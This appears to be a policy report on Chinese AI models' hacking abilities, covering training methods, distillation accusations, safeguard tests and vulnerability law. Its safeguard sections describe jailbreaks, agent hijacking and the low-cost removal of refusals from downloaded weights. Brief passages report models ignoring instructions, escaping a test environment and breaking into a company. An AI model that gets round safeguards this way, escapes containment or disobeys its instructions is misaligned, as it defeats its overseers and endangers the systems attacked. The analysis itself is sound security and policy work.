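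Not all of these interests favor the same result. A government that wants to show American dominance would prefer Chinese models to look weak, while Anthropic's case for restricting powerful models is stronger if GLM-5.3 looks dangerous. Both nevertheless estimated a lag of about four months for GLM-5.3. CAISI has published its methods and error margins in enough detail for others to check, and anyone with the hardware can repeat the GLM-5.2 tests, since the weights and ExploitBench are public. No one outside Anthropic can repeat its private benchmark, and few outsiders can run Mythos Preview, so Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview deserves less confidence than the finding that GLM-5.3 can write exploits.

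## How did Chinese developers build these abilities?

Most of the recent gain came from post-training, in which Chinese developers gave existing models large amounts of practice on programming and some on security. The US government says the companies also relied heavily on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Security companies such as Qihoo 360 have instead built harnesses that improve the performance of models they already have. These methods overlap because developers usually use distilled data in post-training and now train their models inside harnesses.

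### Practice that a machine can mark

GLM-5.3 is the clearest case because, according to Z.ai's release page, *GLM-5.3*, it has the same base as June's GLM-5.2 and "every gain comes from post-training". The published files are consistent with this, since both models have 753 billion parameters. The AI Wire's *Z.ai's GLM-5.3* (2026), a summary of the launch post, reports that the extra work took about a month.

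Post-training usually begins with examples of good work for the model to imitate. Reinforcement learning follows. The model attempts a task, a grading program scores the result, and the training software adjusts the weights so that the choices made in successful attempts become more likely. Z.ai described one version in *GLM-5* (2026), its February technical report on an earlier model. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the software compares each attempt with the group's average:

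advantage = score of the attempt − average score of the group

If four of 16 attempts succeed, scoring 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25. Each success then has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training makes the choices behind the successes more likely and those behind the failures less likely. If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero and the attempts provide no training signal.

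Useful practice tasks therefore have to be hard but within reach. Z.ai selected mathematics and science problems that its older GLM-4.7 rarely or never solved but that stronger models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, could solve. The need for tasks within reach also helps explain why models learn to code before they learn to write exploits. A model that can't write a working program will almost never produce an exploit for the grader to reward.

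On long tasks, some attempts finish much later than others, and the whole group has to wait for the slowest. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the group with a single attempt and compares its score with one predicted by a second network. In tests on a small Alibaba model, the method raised the success rate at repairing real software from 23.0% to 29.8%, while an improved version of the group method reached 27.0%. Z.ai, where the two lead authors were interns, used the method to train GLM-5.2. The paper shows how Z.ai trains models on long tasks, but its experiments cover mathematics and programming, so they don't measure what the method adds to hacking skill.

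In programming, the grader is usually a set of software tests. For GLM-5, Z.ai built more than 10,000 practice environments from real repair requests in nine programming languages. A repair counts if the tests that exposed the fault now pass and the tests that passed before still do. The newsletter The Batch reports in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* that GLM-5.3 needed more environments than Z.ai's staff could build, so AI agents built some of them. In one task, the model had to find out why a machine-learning system had slowed down, fix the problem and prove that the fix did not harm the results. Z.ai trusted a grader only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one.

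The phone maker Xiaomi has published the most detailed Chinese account of applying the same training to security. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), its October technical report, describes giving the model a program and a known flaw and rewarding it for producing an input that triggers the flaw. Complex programs can crash in dozens of ways, so an automatic check confirms that the crash is the intended one. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source software for faults, supplies tens of thousands of confirmed flaws to practise on, far more examples than there are for any other kind of security task.

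Security made up 4% of Xiaomi's training tasks, or about 63 of the 1,568 in each round, while coding made up 68%. Reinforcement learning for the larger of its two models cost a total of $2.6 million. A company already paying for this much coding training can add some security tasks cheaply. Xiaomi reports that its models' scores on its own cyber benchmark rose during training, but because the models trained on security and coding tasks together, it is unclear how much each contributed.

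Exploiting a flaw takes much more than triggering it, but a grader can check exploits automatically too, for example by testing whether the model gained access it should not have. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) measured the effect of rewards based on such checks on a small model. The model had an ordinary user's account on practice Linux machines and had to gain an administrator's powers. With imitation alone, its success rate within 20 rounds was 76%. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 87% and 90%, depending on the reward design. The reinforcement learning figures are from the best of ten checkpoints for each design, so they are slightly inflated.

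With further training, the success rate on unfamiliar machines fell to between 75% and 87%, while success on the practice machines stayed high, because the model was learning the practice set. To keep improving a model's exploit-writing, developers therefore need varied tasks as well as more computing time, which fits Z.ai's emphasis on a larger and more diverse set of environments.

### GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 compared

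Z.ai published these scores, with Anthropic's Mythos 5 for comparison:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (triggering known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (progress towards browser exploits) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym (writing exploits), two hours | 29 of 869 tasks | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, six hours | 39 of 869 tasks | 130 | 247 |

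The gains are larger for exploits than for triggering flaws. GLM-5.2 already did well on CyberGym and had little room to improve, but this could explain only part of the difference, because the odds of success also rose less on CyberGym than on ExploitGym. They rose by a factor of about 1.6 on CyberGym and about 3.7 on the six-hour version of ExploitGym, where the success rate went from 4.5% to 15.0%.

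Z.ai may have copied its ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 from the joint British and American assessment, because the figures match to the decimal point and Z.ai's notes describe a test set-up only for GLM-5.3. If so, the GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 scores come from different set-ups. GPT-5.5's ExploitBench score has varied by about 14 points between set-ups, less than half of the 30 points GLM-5.3 gained. Outside tests also support a real improvement, since GLM-5.2 produced no complete browser exploits in the two governments' tests, while GLM-5.3 produced dozens in Anthropic's.

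The ExploitGym comparison with other Chinese models is less fair. Z.ai adjusted the time limit for the speed of each model's service, using 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 could therefore write almost three times as much as Kimi K3 in six hours, which probably accounts for some of its lead of 130 tasks to 70.

### Was the ability "emergent"?

Z.ai calls GLM-5.3's cyber ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. KrASIA took this to mean that the company had not trained a dedicated security model and that the ability appeared as Z.ai expanded its software-engineering practice. The Batch, however, reports that Z.ai deliberately added data and environments that rewarded the model for finding security flaws, which agrees with the earlier Axios report of practice on cyber tasks. Both accounts can be true, since a general-purpose model can receive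 some security training.

Z.ai seems to have been surprised by how far the model's skill spread from finding flaws to exploiting them. According to The Batch, the company wanted the model to get better at finding flaws and did not intend to more than double its ExploitBench score. But the same article says that the model improved by pursuing "available rewards for exploiting vulnerabilities", which suggests that at least some practice tasks rewarded exploitation directly. If so, some improvement at exploitation was to be expected, though perhaps not such a large one.

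Older scores are better evidence for emergence. Noze's *GLM-5.3* lists CyberGym results of 23.5% for GLM-4.7, 43.2% for GLM-5 and 68.7% for GLM-5.1, so most of the increase came before GLM-5.3. The GLM-5 report lists software engineering, command-line work and web search as fields of practice for agents, but not security. Some of the early progress probably came from general coding ability. But GLM-5 was also about twice the size of its predecessor, which could explain part of its gain.

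A comparison of GLM-5.3 with Kimi K3 suggests that coding ability alone was not enough for writing exploits. In Z.ai's tests, the two models scored within a point of each other on two coding benchmarks, with 88.2% and 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 66.9% and 67.5% on DeepSWE. They also tied on a general index compiled by the research firm Artificial Analysis. But GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, while K3 scored 32.2%. Z.ai's security practice is the most obvious explanation, although the companies' training must have differed in many other ways.

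The clearest test of how much the security tasks contributed to GLM-5.3's cyber abilities would be to repeat its post-training without them. Z.ai has not disclosed the model's training data, and the release page still cites the February report on GLM-5 as the model's technical report. Outsiders therefore do not know how many security tasks Z.ai used, how many of them involved writing exploits, or whether any of the data came from another company's model.

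### Distillation and the American accusations

Z.ai's statement that every gain came from post-training does not rule out distillation, since developers would normally use distilled data at that stage. In distillation, a developer sends many tasks to a stronger "teacher" model and collects its answers, along with its reasoning and tool commands where these are visible. The developer discards the poor answers and trains its own "student" model to reproduce the rest, word by word. The student can then learn from competent attempts instead of having to find them by trial and error.

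Distillation also makes reinforcement learning easier to start, because a student model that has copied some successful work is less likely to fail every attempt. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) combined the two methods to train an agent that finds flaws in code. The researchers first trained a smaller model on a teacher model's investigations of code, keeping only those that passed a filter, and then used reinforcement learning. When they rewarded only the correct verdict, the agent tended to guess without gathering evidence, so they changed the reward to also check the evidence it cited.

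Developers routinely distil their own models. Z.ai finished GLM-5's training by distilling from earlier versions of the same model, to recover skills that later training had weakened. The dispute is over Chinese companies distilling American models against the owners' terms. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, as Just Security reported. The White House made a similar accusation in April. China's embassy called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

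On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cyber-defence agency CISA published a joint advisory naming six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports the agencies' claims that Moonshot used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that Z.ai took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop step-by-step reasoning. The agencies also trace DeepSeek's campaign to late 2024 and argue that its $5.6 million training cost for DeepSeek-V3 is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

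Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than that the government directed them. SecureWorld notes that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction.

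American companies can see which accounts queried their models and what prompts they sent. These records are reasonable evidence that large-scale extraction took place, but they do not show how much the extracted data improved any Chinese model. Measuring the improvement would require the Chinese companies' training records, or an experiment that trained the same model with and without the data.

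The volume alone is hard to interpret. Ten billion tokens would be about 0.04% of the 28.5 trillion on which Z.ai trained GLM-5's base model, but a developer would use distilled data mainly in post-training, where a few billion carefully chosen tokens can matter a great deal. SecureWorld lists reasoning, software engineering, mathematics and legal work among the targets, but not hacking, so any contribution to cyber ability was probably indirect, through better coding and reasoning.

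GLM-5.3's reported ExploitBench score gives a more specific reason to doubt that copying explains its skill at writing exploits. In CAISI's tests on that benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored well below its two alleged teachers, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, as one would expect if it had learned by copying them. GLM-5.3's reported score is 54.4%, compared with 40.7% for the better of the two teachers. Differences in set-up could account for some of that lead, and a student model can overtake its teacher through later reinforcement learning. But imitation alone does not usually teach a model to do what its teacher cannot. Unless Z.ai also had access to a stronger teacher, its own training probably produced much of the improvement.

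Axios reported in June that researchers at Graphistry, a data-analysis company, suspected that GLM-5.2 was an illegal distillation. That would fit this account, since distillation could have supplied the reasoning skills that GLM-5.3's later training built on.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that abilities acquired by distillation may not last as American companies get better at detecting it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Better detection could slow development of the next model, but it would not remove abilities from the weights that Chinese companies have already published.

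### Does distillation explain Kimi K3's weakness at exploits?

Kimi K3 codes about as well as Fable 5, the model it allegedly copied. In Z.ai's tests, Kimi K3 scored 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 67.5% on DeepSWE, compared with 88.0% and 69.7% for Fable 5. Yet it captured fewer than half as many ExploitBench flags as the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain the mismatch. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced offensive work, so data collected from Claude would contain plenty of programming and very little exploitation, and a model trained on it would be better at programming than at exploitation.

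The American scores fit this idea. The British and American institutes turned off the American models' system-level safeguards before testing them, so they measured abilities that a distiller using the public service could hardly have reached. K3 also did much better on CyberGym, scoring 80.0% to Fable 5's 83.8%, as would be expected if the filters let through more flaw-finding than exploit-writing.

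The same pattern would also appear if exploits are simply harder to write. Anthropic's own Opus 4.6 was a strong programmer but rarely managed to write a working exploit, and nobody has suggested that distillation from a filtered rival caused this weakness. GLM-5.3 also fits The Decoder's explanation poorly. The US agencies accuse both Z.ai and Moonshot of distilling filtered American models, but Z.ai's GLM-5.3 writes exploits fairly often.

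The simplest explanation is that K3 had too little practice writing exploits. If Moonshot did rely on Claude, the filters may be one reason, because they would have kept K3 from learning the skill by example. Moonshot could still have created its own practice tasks, as Z.ai and Xiaomi did. American filters can therefore delay the spread of this skill through distillation, but they can't stop a developer from directly training a model to write exploits. The Decoder's explanation remains plausible for K3, but testing it would require knowing what was in Moonshot's training data.

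### Qihoo 360's harness

According to The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos*, Qihoo 360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, says the best Chinese models are 20 to 30 percent behind the best Western ones, although it is unclear what he was measuring. To make up for this, his company combines models with automated security tools and the knowledge of its own specialists. Tulongfeng uses this combination to search for vulnerabilities, and its companion, Yitianzhen, automates defence. Zhou argued that China could not wait for better models before starting to look for vulnerabilities.

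A harness can make up for a weaker model. Specialists can use it to direct the model to the parts of a program worth examining, as Semgrep's did. Noze gives an idea of how much such direction can matter. On CyberGym, OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.45% of tasks when given the least information about the flaw and on 17.12% when given the most. Conventional tools can then check the flaws the model reports and discard most of the false ones.

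Repeated attempts also narrow the relative gap between models. If a strong model finds a particular flaw in 13% of attempts and a weaker one in 10%, roughly the gap Zhou described, then after 20 independent attempts the strong model has a 94% chance of having found the flaw at least once and the weaker one 88%. Real attempts are less independent, so the gap closes more slowly. The method also requires an easy way to recognise success, and it doesn't help with tasks the weaker model can never do. A harness like Tulongfeng should therefore help most with finding flaws and least with writing difficult exploits.

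Harnesses and training are becoming harder to separate. Xiaomi trained its models in four simple harnesses, then tested them on programming tasks in three others, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The average success rate in the unfamiliar harnesses rose from about 50% to 66% during training, so most of the benefit carried over. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 in Claude Code for all the cyber tests in the table above, so its scores reflect a Chinese model working inside an American company's harness.

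Zhou said Tulongfeng had flagged 3,432 vulnerabilities. The Decoder points out that nobody can verify such claims without independent tests. The total does not show how many of the flaws were new, how many were serious, how many the software's maintainers confirmed, or how much of the work people did. It also does not show which models Tulongfeng used, so readers cannot use it to compare those models with Mythos Preview.

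Qihoo 360's count of 3,432 could mean very different things depending on what the company considers a vulnerability. CyberGym reported one confirmed zero-day for every 84 crashes, and at that rate 3,432 unreviewed crashes would contain about 41. Nothing suggests that Qihoo 360 counted raw crashes, and if its specialists confirmed each finding, the result would be impressive. The company would have to let outsiders examine a sample of the findings or run Tulongfeng on software with known flaws to settle the matter.

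## What safeguards do Chinese models carry, and do they hold?

The leading Chinese models now refuse most requests that openly state a malicious purpose. They rarely refuse to do the technical work of an attack when the request doesn't state its purpose, and anyone who downloads the weights can remove most of the refusals. Since August 2026, several Chinese developers have become more careful about what they release. Moonshot and Tencent have gone furthest, removing hacking material from the training of their open models, but no outside test has confirmed how much this reduces the models' hacking ability.

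### What the developers say they do

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and had built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, as Baptista and Chen reported. The company said these protections could distinguish harmful activity from bug-fixing, security teaching and authorised testing. The refusal training is part of the model's weights, while the screening and monitoring run on Z.ai's own service.

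Z.ai also released the model in stages. It gave a small group of launch partners access first and held back the weights for about two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. It planned to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users under a "trusted access" programme. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters he knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

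It is unclear how tightly Z.ai restricted the model before the weights came out. An article republished by traeai describes a limited release to trusted partners, but The Batch's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, written during that period, lists subscriptions from $18 a month among the ways to use the model. Both accounts could be right if subscribers got the general model and only partners got the sensitive functions.

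The weights appeared on 25 August, 11 days after the announcement, according to Noze's *GLM-5.3*. Ding and Anderson report for Bloomberg that Z.ai alerted organisations to vulnerabilities before publishing the weights. Axios reports Z.ai's claim that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. But software makers usually need longer than 11 days to repair flaws and get the fixes to users. Anthropic was still withholding Mythos Preview from general release in November, seven months after announcing it.

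A more basic limit is that the trusted-access programme controls who gets help with sensitive work only on Z.ai's own servers. The ability to do that work is in the weights, which anyone can download. Z.ai acknowledged at the launch that it could not control how people modified or used the model afterwards.

The licence has one added condition: a company that rents out access to the model and has more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use. This could affect a large cloud provider but is unlikely to affect an attacker. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash is released under the standard MIT licence, without that condition. Noze counted 441,348 downloads of it by 2 September, compared with 94,403 for the main model.

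Z.ai has published much less about how well its safeguards work than about what its models can do. Its release page *GLM-5.3* gives results on 16 benchmarks, none of which measures refusals. The company reported no safeguard results for GLM-5.2 either, so the public evidence comes mainly from outside testers.

### What outside testers found

Chinese models started with weak safeguards. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 had complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around a model's refusals. The American models tested for comparison complied with 8%. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on, an attack known as hijacking.

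GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026. CAISI gave it 30 requests for help with offensive cyber work, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. Testers tried the requests unaltered and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them both times, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. Publicly known hijacking attacks never succeeded against it. When CAISI searched automatically for new hijacking attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones.

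By contrast, GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI gave it from ExploitBench. Ten tasks is a small sample, and a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still refuse none out of ten about 6% of the time. But later tests gave similar results. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks. Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks Irregular gave it, which included simulated multi-step attacks, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns*.

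A refusal would not always have been the right response. Security researchers write exploits to prove that a flaw is serious, and companies pay specialists to attack their networks. Anthropic says cyber safeguards are particularly difficult to design because harmful and legitimate work overlap in this way. The tests therefore show that the models' refusals do little to limit exploit-writing when nobody mentions a crime, not that the models failed to recognise obvious crimes. Providers are left to rely on filters and identity checks to tell attackers from defenders.

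In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 refused a direct malicious request in a simulated attack. After the researchers made a simple change to how they presented the request, the model took part in the attack 64% of the time, Kumari reports. A second technique raised this to 92%, and a copy of the model with weakened refusals took part every time. Fasano and colleagues report that the same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

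ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* points out that the three percentages come from different conditions, so the 100% figure does not mean that the released model's safeguards always fail. The 64% figure is the most useful for judging the model as Z.ai published it, because getting it did not require changing the weights.

CAISI found GLM-5.2 fairly resistant to public jailbreaks, but its successor, GLM-5.3, usually complied in Anthropic's tests. The models and tests were different, but the stated purpose of the requests probably explains much of the gap. CAISI chose requests with an explicitly malicious purpose, which GLM-5.2 seems to have detected, while Anthropic's researchers made the purpose look acceptable. A determined attacker has no reason to be honest about the purpose, so Anthropic's result is the better guide to how much protection the refusals give against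 one.

Companies that run these models as agents also need them to stay within limits when nobody is trying to misuse them. Qazinform reports that GLM-5.3 kept reproducing code from memory against instructions, so Irregular recommended that organisations test whether a model obeys restrictions, as well as how well it performs, before giving it more access or autonomy. Kimi K3 broke out of a UK AISI testing environment, although it did not try to breach other companies' websites.

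### What happens once the weights are public

A provider's filters and bans do not affect anyone who runs a downloaded model, because the requests never pass through the provider's servers. The developer also cannot fix a weak safeguard in copies that people already have, because it cannot update or recall them. Another company hosting the model can add its own filters, but an attacker can avoid that company.

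Downloadable Chinese models do come trained to refuse some requests. But developers typically add refusals late in training, after the model has gained most of its knowledge, so someone can weaken the refusals and leave most of the model's abilities intact.

Anthropic researchers modified GLM-5.3 to test how well its safeguards could be removed, using about 2,200 hours of processor time at a computing cost of roughly $4,400, according to ITmedia. Refusals fell from above 90% to about 3% and 2% on two standard sets of harmful requests, and to 12% on a third. The modified model did as well as the original on tests of scientific ability and lost only a few percent on some cyber tests. Many users would not need to spend the $4,400, because several developers had published modified versions within days of the model's launch.

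For this reason, CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2. A good score on refusal tests is therefore some evidence of how a Chinese model will respond to a careless or inexperienced user, but very little evidence of what a capable attacker can get from it.

Running a modified GLM-5.3 at a workable speed takes an enormous amount of computing power, according to Tom's Hardware. This would stop someone with a laptop, but a criminal group could rent servers, as CAISI did for GLM-5.2. Other developers quickly published compressed versions, which Noze says can run on a laboratory's hardware. The Flash version is less than half the size, and after modification it refused only 14% of harmful requests. Flash also wrote the $20.40 browser exploit in Anthropic's tests.

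It is harder to say how much harm has followed. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in the six weeks since its weights came out. He thought this weakened the case for banning open models, according to the hosting company Donweb's article, also titled *GLM-5.3*. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against an immediate wave of them, but weak evidence that the model is safe, because six weeks is a short time and investigators usually can't see which model an attacker ran on private machines.

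### Is the comparison with American models fair?

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers without adding any filters. It tested the American models through cloud services, with the safeguards the public gets. It did not use Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services, and it warned that results from those might differ, especially in safeguard tests. CAISI therefore compared a Chinese model alone with American models plus their developers' filters.

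This is a fair comparison of what an attacker would face, because an attacker can run the Chinese model without Z.ai's filters. But it is a poor guide to how carefully Z.ai protects its own service. A company deciding whether to let its staff use that service would need a test of the filters, and neither CAISI nor Anthropic has published one.

Kimi K3, by contrast, may have been tested with Moonshot's own filters on. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment before the promised release of the weights, and said that K3's hosting set-up limited which tests they could run. They did not say whether any of Moonshot's filters were on. If any were on, they also failed to stop the attacks.

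Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude running all its safeguards. Outsiders cannot modify Claude in the same way because they do not have its weights. Tom's Hardware notes that the unmodified GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models did. That suggests Z.ai took refusal training seriously, and that much of the difference between the companies comes from access to the weights and the filters around the model. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but its finding that the refusals are easy to remove agrees with CAISI's general warning about open-weight models.

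American safeguards have failed too. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group misused the company's model against roughly 30 organisations. The group got past the model's protections, but Anthropic was monitoring its service, detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and disrupted it. Z.ai could in principle do this with customers of its own service, but not with someone running a downloaded copy of its model. Anthropic evidently expects more failures, since it has invited security researchers to report jailbreaks that work against Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards.

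Strict safeguards can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026, American models refused to help because of their guardrails, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. Investigators have to examine the attacker's tools and commands, and a filter can easily mistake that work for an attack. One case does not show how often this happens, but it shows that a high refusal rate does not always mean a better safeguard.

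### Releasing models with less hacking ability

In autumn 2026, Moonshot and Tencent instead tried keeping some cyber ability out of the model. An attacker who removed such a model's refusals would gain less, because the model would have less of that ability.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and promised to publish its weights by 4 November. The company had found that texts and tasks about hacking had got into its mid-training data, used between a model's first general training and post-training, and into its reinforcement learning environments, according to The News' *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Moonshot removed the cyber material from both and kept the general programming material.

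Moonshot then compared the result with a similar version trained without these measures. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the unfiltered version scored 90.5% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, and K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%. K3.1 Pro failed twice as often but still succeeded at most of the test. It also outperformed the previous Kimi model, so users who switch to it get a better hacking tool, though a weaker one than they would have had without the measures.

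The drop might be larger on harder tasks. Both versions scored near the top of Moonshot's test, so it could not show much difference between them, and writing browser exploits seems to depend more on specific practice than finding flaws does. UK AISI or CAISI could check this by giving K3.1 Pro the tests they gave Kimi K3, which produced no complete exploits on ExploitBench. If K3.1 Pro also produced none, the filtering would look more effective than Moonshot's figures suggest.

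No independent test has confirmed the reduction. K3.1 Pro did much worse than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on BB Arena's web tasks. This fits Moonshot's account but doesn't confirm it, because the benchmark didn't include an unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro, which might have done no better.

There is even less evidence for Tencent's Hy4, released on 4 November. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that the company limited the model's cyber training to defensive uses, such as identifying flaws and helping to fix them. It left out material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and testing systems for weaknesses. Tencent's own specialists found no sign of a higher risk that the model would help users break into software, but they assessed the finished model, so their finding doesn't show how much the filtering contributed. Tencent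 said it would publish the weights later, with a report on its safety testing.

A buyer with enough money could restore some of the missing ability by training the model further. Xiaomi's published costs suggest a price of roughly $100,000, based on the security tasks' proportional share of its reinforcement learning bill, though Kimi K3.1 Pro is a very large model and could cost more. The buyer would also need suitable practice tasks and people who know how to train models. A government could manage this, but many criminal groups probably could not, though they could remove GLM-5.3's refusals for a fraction of the price. Filtering is therefore a stronger barrier than refusals, mostly against less capable attackers.

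Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson in an interview that removing offensive material is "a good balance between cost and effectiveness", but not a perfect one.

The developers say that the filtering did not reduce their models' coding skill much. Moonshot said K3.1 Pro kept its general programming ability, and Tencent reported that Hy4 was better at software development than its August predecessor, according to UA.News' *Tencent unveils Hy4 AI model with safeguards against cyber misuse*. Neither statement measures the filtering's effect. A new model can improve on an old one and still be worse at coding than it would have been with the cyber material left in. Moonshot could show the effect on its own model by publishing coding scores for the two versions it compared on hacking.

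Filtering may do little harm to a model's programming ability, since Kimi K3 is a strong programmer but not much good at writing exploits. But filtering can achieve only so much, because a model that reads and writes code well will be able to find many flaws without special training. K3.1 Pro's score of 81% is consistent with this.

Such safeguards would hinder defenders to some extent in any case. Security companies routinely test systems for weaknesses, and Tencent left material on this out of Hy4's training. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect and secure their own software, including older systems that get little attention. A model that finds a flaw but can't show what an attacker could do with it is less useful for deciding which repairs are urgent.

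Alibaba instead released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without weights. Users cannot download or modify the full version, so Alibaba can keep its filters in place, watch for misuse and correct mistakes. If the filters work, this protects against misuse more reliably than refusals in a downloadable model. But the new version lacks the main attraction of earlier Qwen models, which are among the most downloaded open-weight models in the world.

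Ding and Anderson link these changes to the Chinese government's draft export ban on AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure or government networks. The draft cannot have been the original reason for Moonshot's filtering, since the company announced K3.1 Pro only about a week after the proposal, too soon to have filtered the data and trained the model. Moonshot may have acted on earlier signals from Beijing or out of concern about misuse. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' cyber ability would reach a threshold "where it's actually possible to do harm".

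Moonshot said it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If another developer publishes a stronger hacking model, Moonshot could therefore release one equally strong without abandoning that aim. GLM-5.3 has been available since August, and a later policy change cannot withdraw the copies people have downloaded.

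## What does the Chinese state require of its developers?

China strictly regulates what happens after someone finds a software flaw, but it has few rules limiting how good an AI model may be at hacking. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the government within two days, and other agencies, including an intelligence service, can then access the report. The binding rules for AI models deal mainly with what chatbots tell the public.

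### The two-day rule

The industry ministry, the police ministry and the internet regulator jointly issued the vulnerability rules in July 2021. The rules took effect that September, and *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) still lists them as part of current Chinese law.

Duan and Xie (2021), in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, describe the duties the provisions place on each kind of company or person. A maker of hardware or software must check a suspected flaw at once, assess how much damage it could do and start fixing it. Within two days it must report the flaw on the industry ministry's platform. It must also alert the supplier if the flaw is in a component it bought, and tell its users how to protect themselves. Regulators can fine a maker up to 500,000 yuan (about $74,000) if it refuses to correct a breach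 or the breach has severe consequences.

The rules encourage but do not require people who find a flaw in another organisation's product to tell the maker and file the flaw with state databases. Other accounts describe a broader reporting duty. According to *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), a report by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, companies and researchers must submit every flaw they discover.

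Duan and Xie's reading is closer to the text, but officials have enforced a broader duty. In December 2021, regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because the company had failed to report a flaw in Log4j, an open-source component that Alibaba did not make. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, take the case as a sign that researchers must report flaws in other companies' code too. An AI developer whose model finds flaws in foreign software therefore has good reason to report them, even if the text does not require it.

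People who find a security flaw may not publish it before the maker has dealt with it. Anyone who thinks it necessary to publish earlier must assess the case with the maker and report it to the industry and police ministries. They must publish the remedy together with the flaw, and they may not exaggerate the danger or release tools made specifically for attacks. During major national events, they also need the police ministry's approval to publish.

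For people outside China, the most important restriction is on unpublished flaws. Someone who finds one may tell the product's maker, even a foreign one, but no other foreign organisation or person. A Chinese lab could report a flaw in Linux to its maintainers but not to CISA, the American cyber-defence agency.

### Do the reports reach the Ministry of State Security?

The industry ministry has to share the vulnerability reports it receives with the police ministry and with CNCERT, the national computer emergency team. Cary and Del Rosso used official documents and membership lists to trace where the reports can go next. CNCERT runs its own database and shares the contents with partner organisations, which are supposed to use them to protect customers. The partners include the Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security's 13th Bureau and Topsec, a military contractor connected to the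 hack of the American health insurer Anthem. The documents are good evidence that the intelligence service has access to the database's contents, but they do not show that it received any particular flaw.

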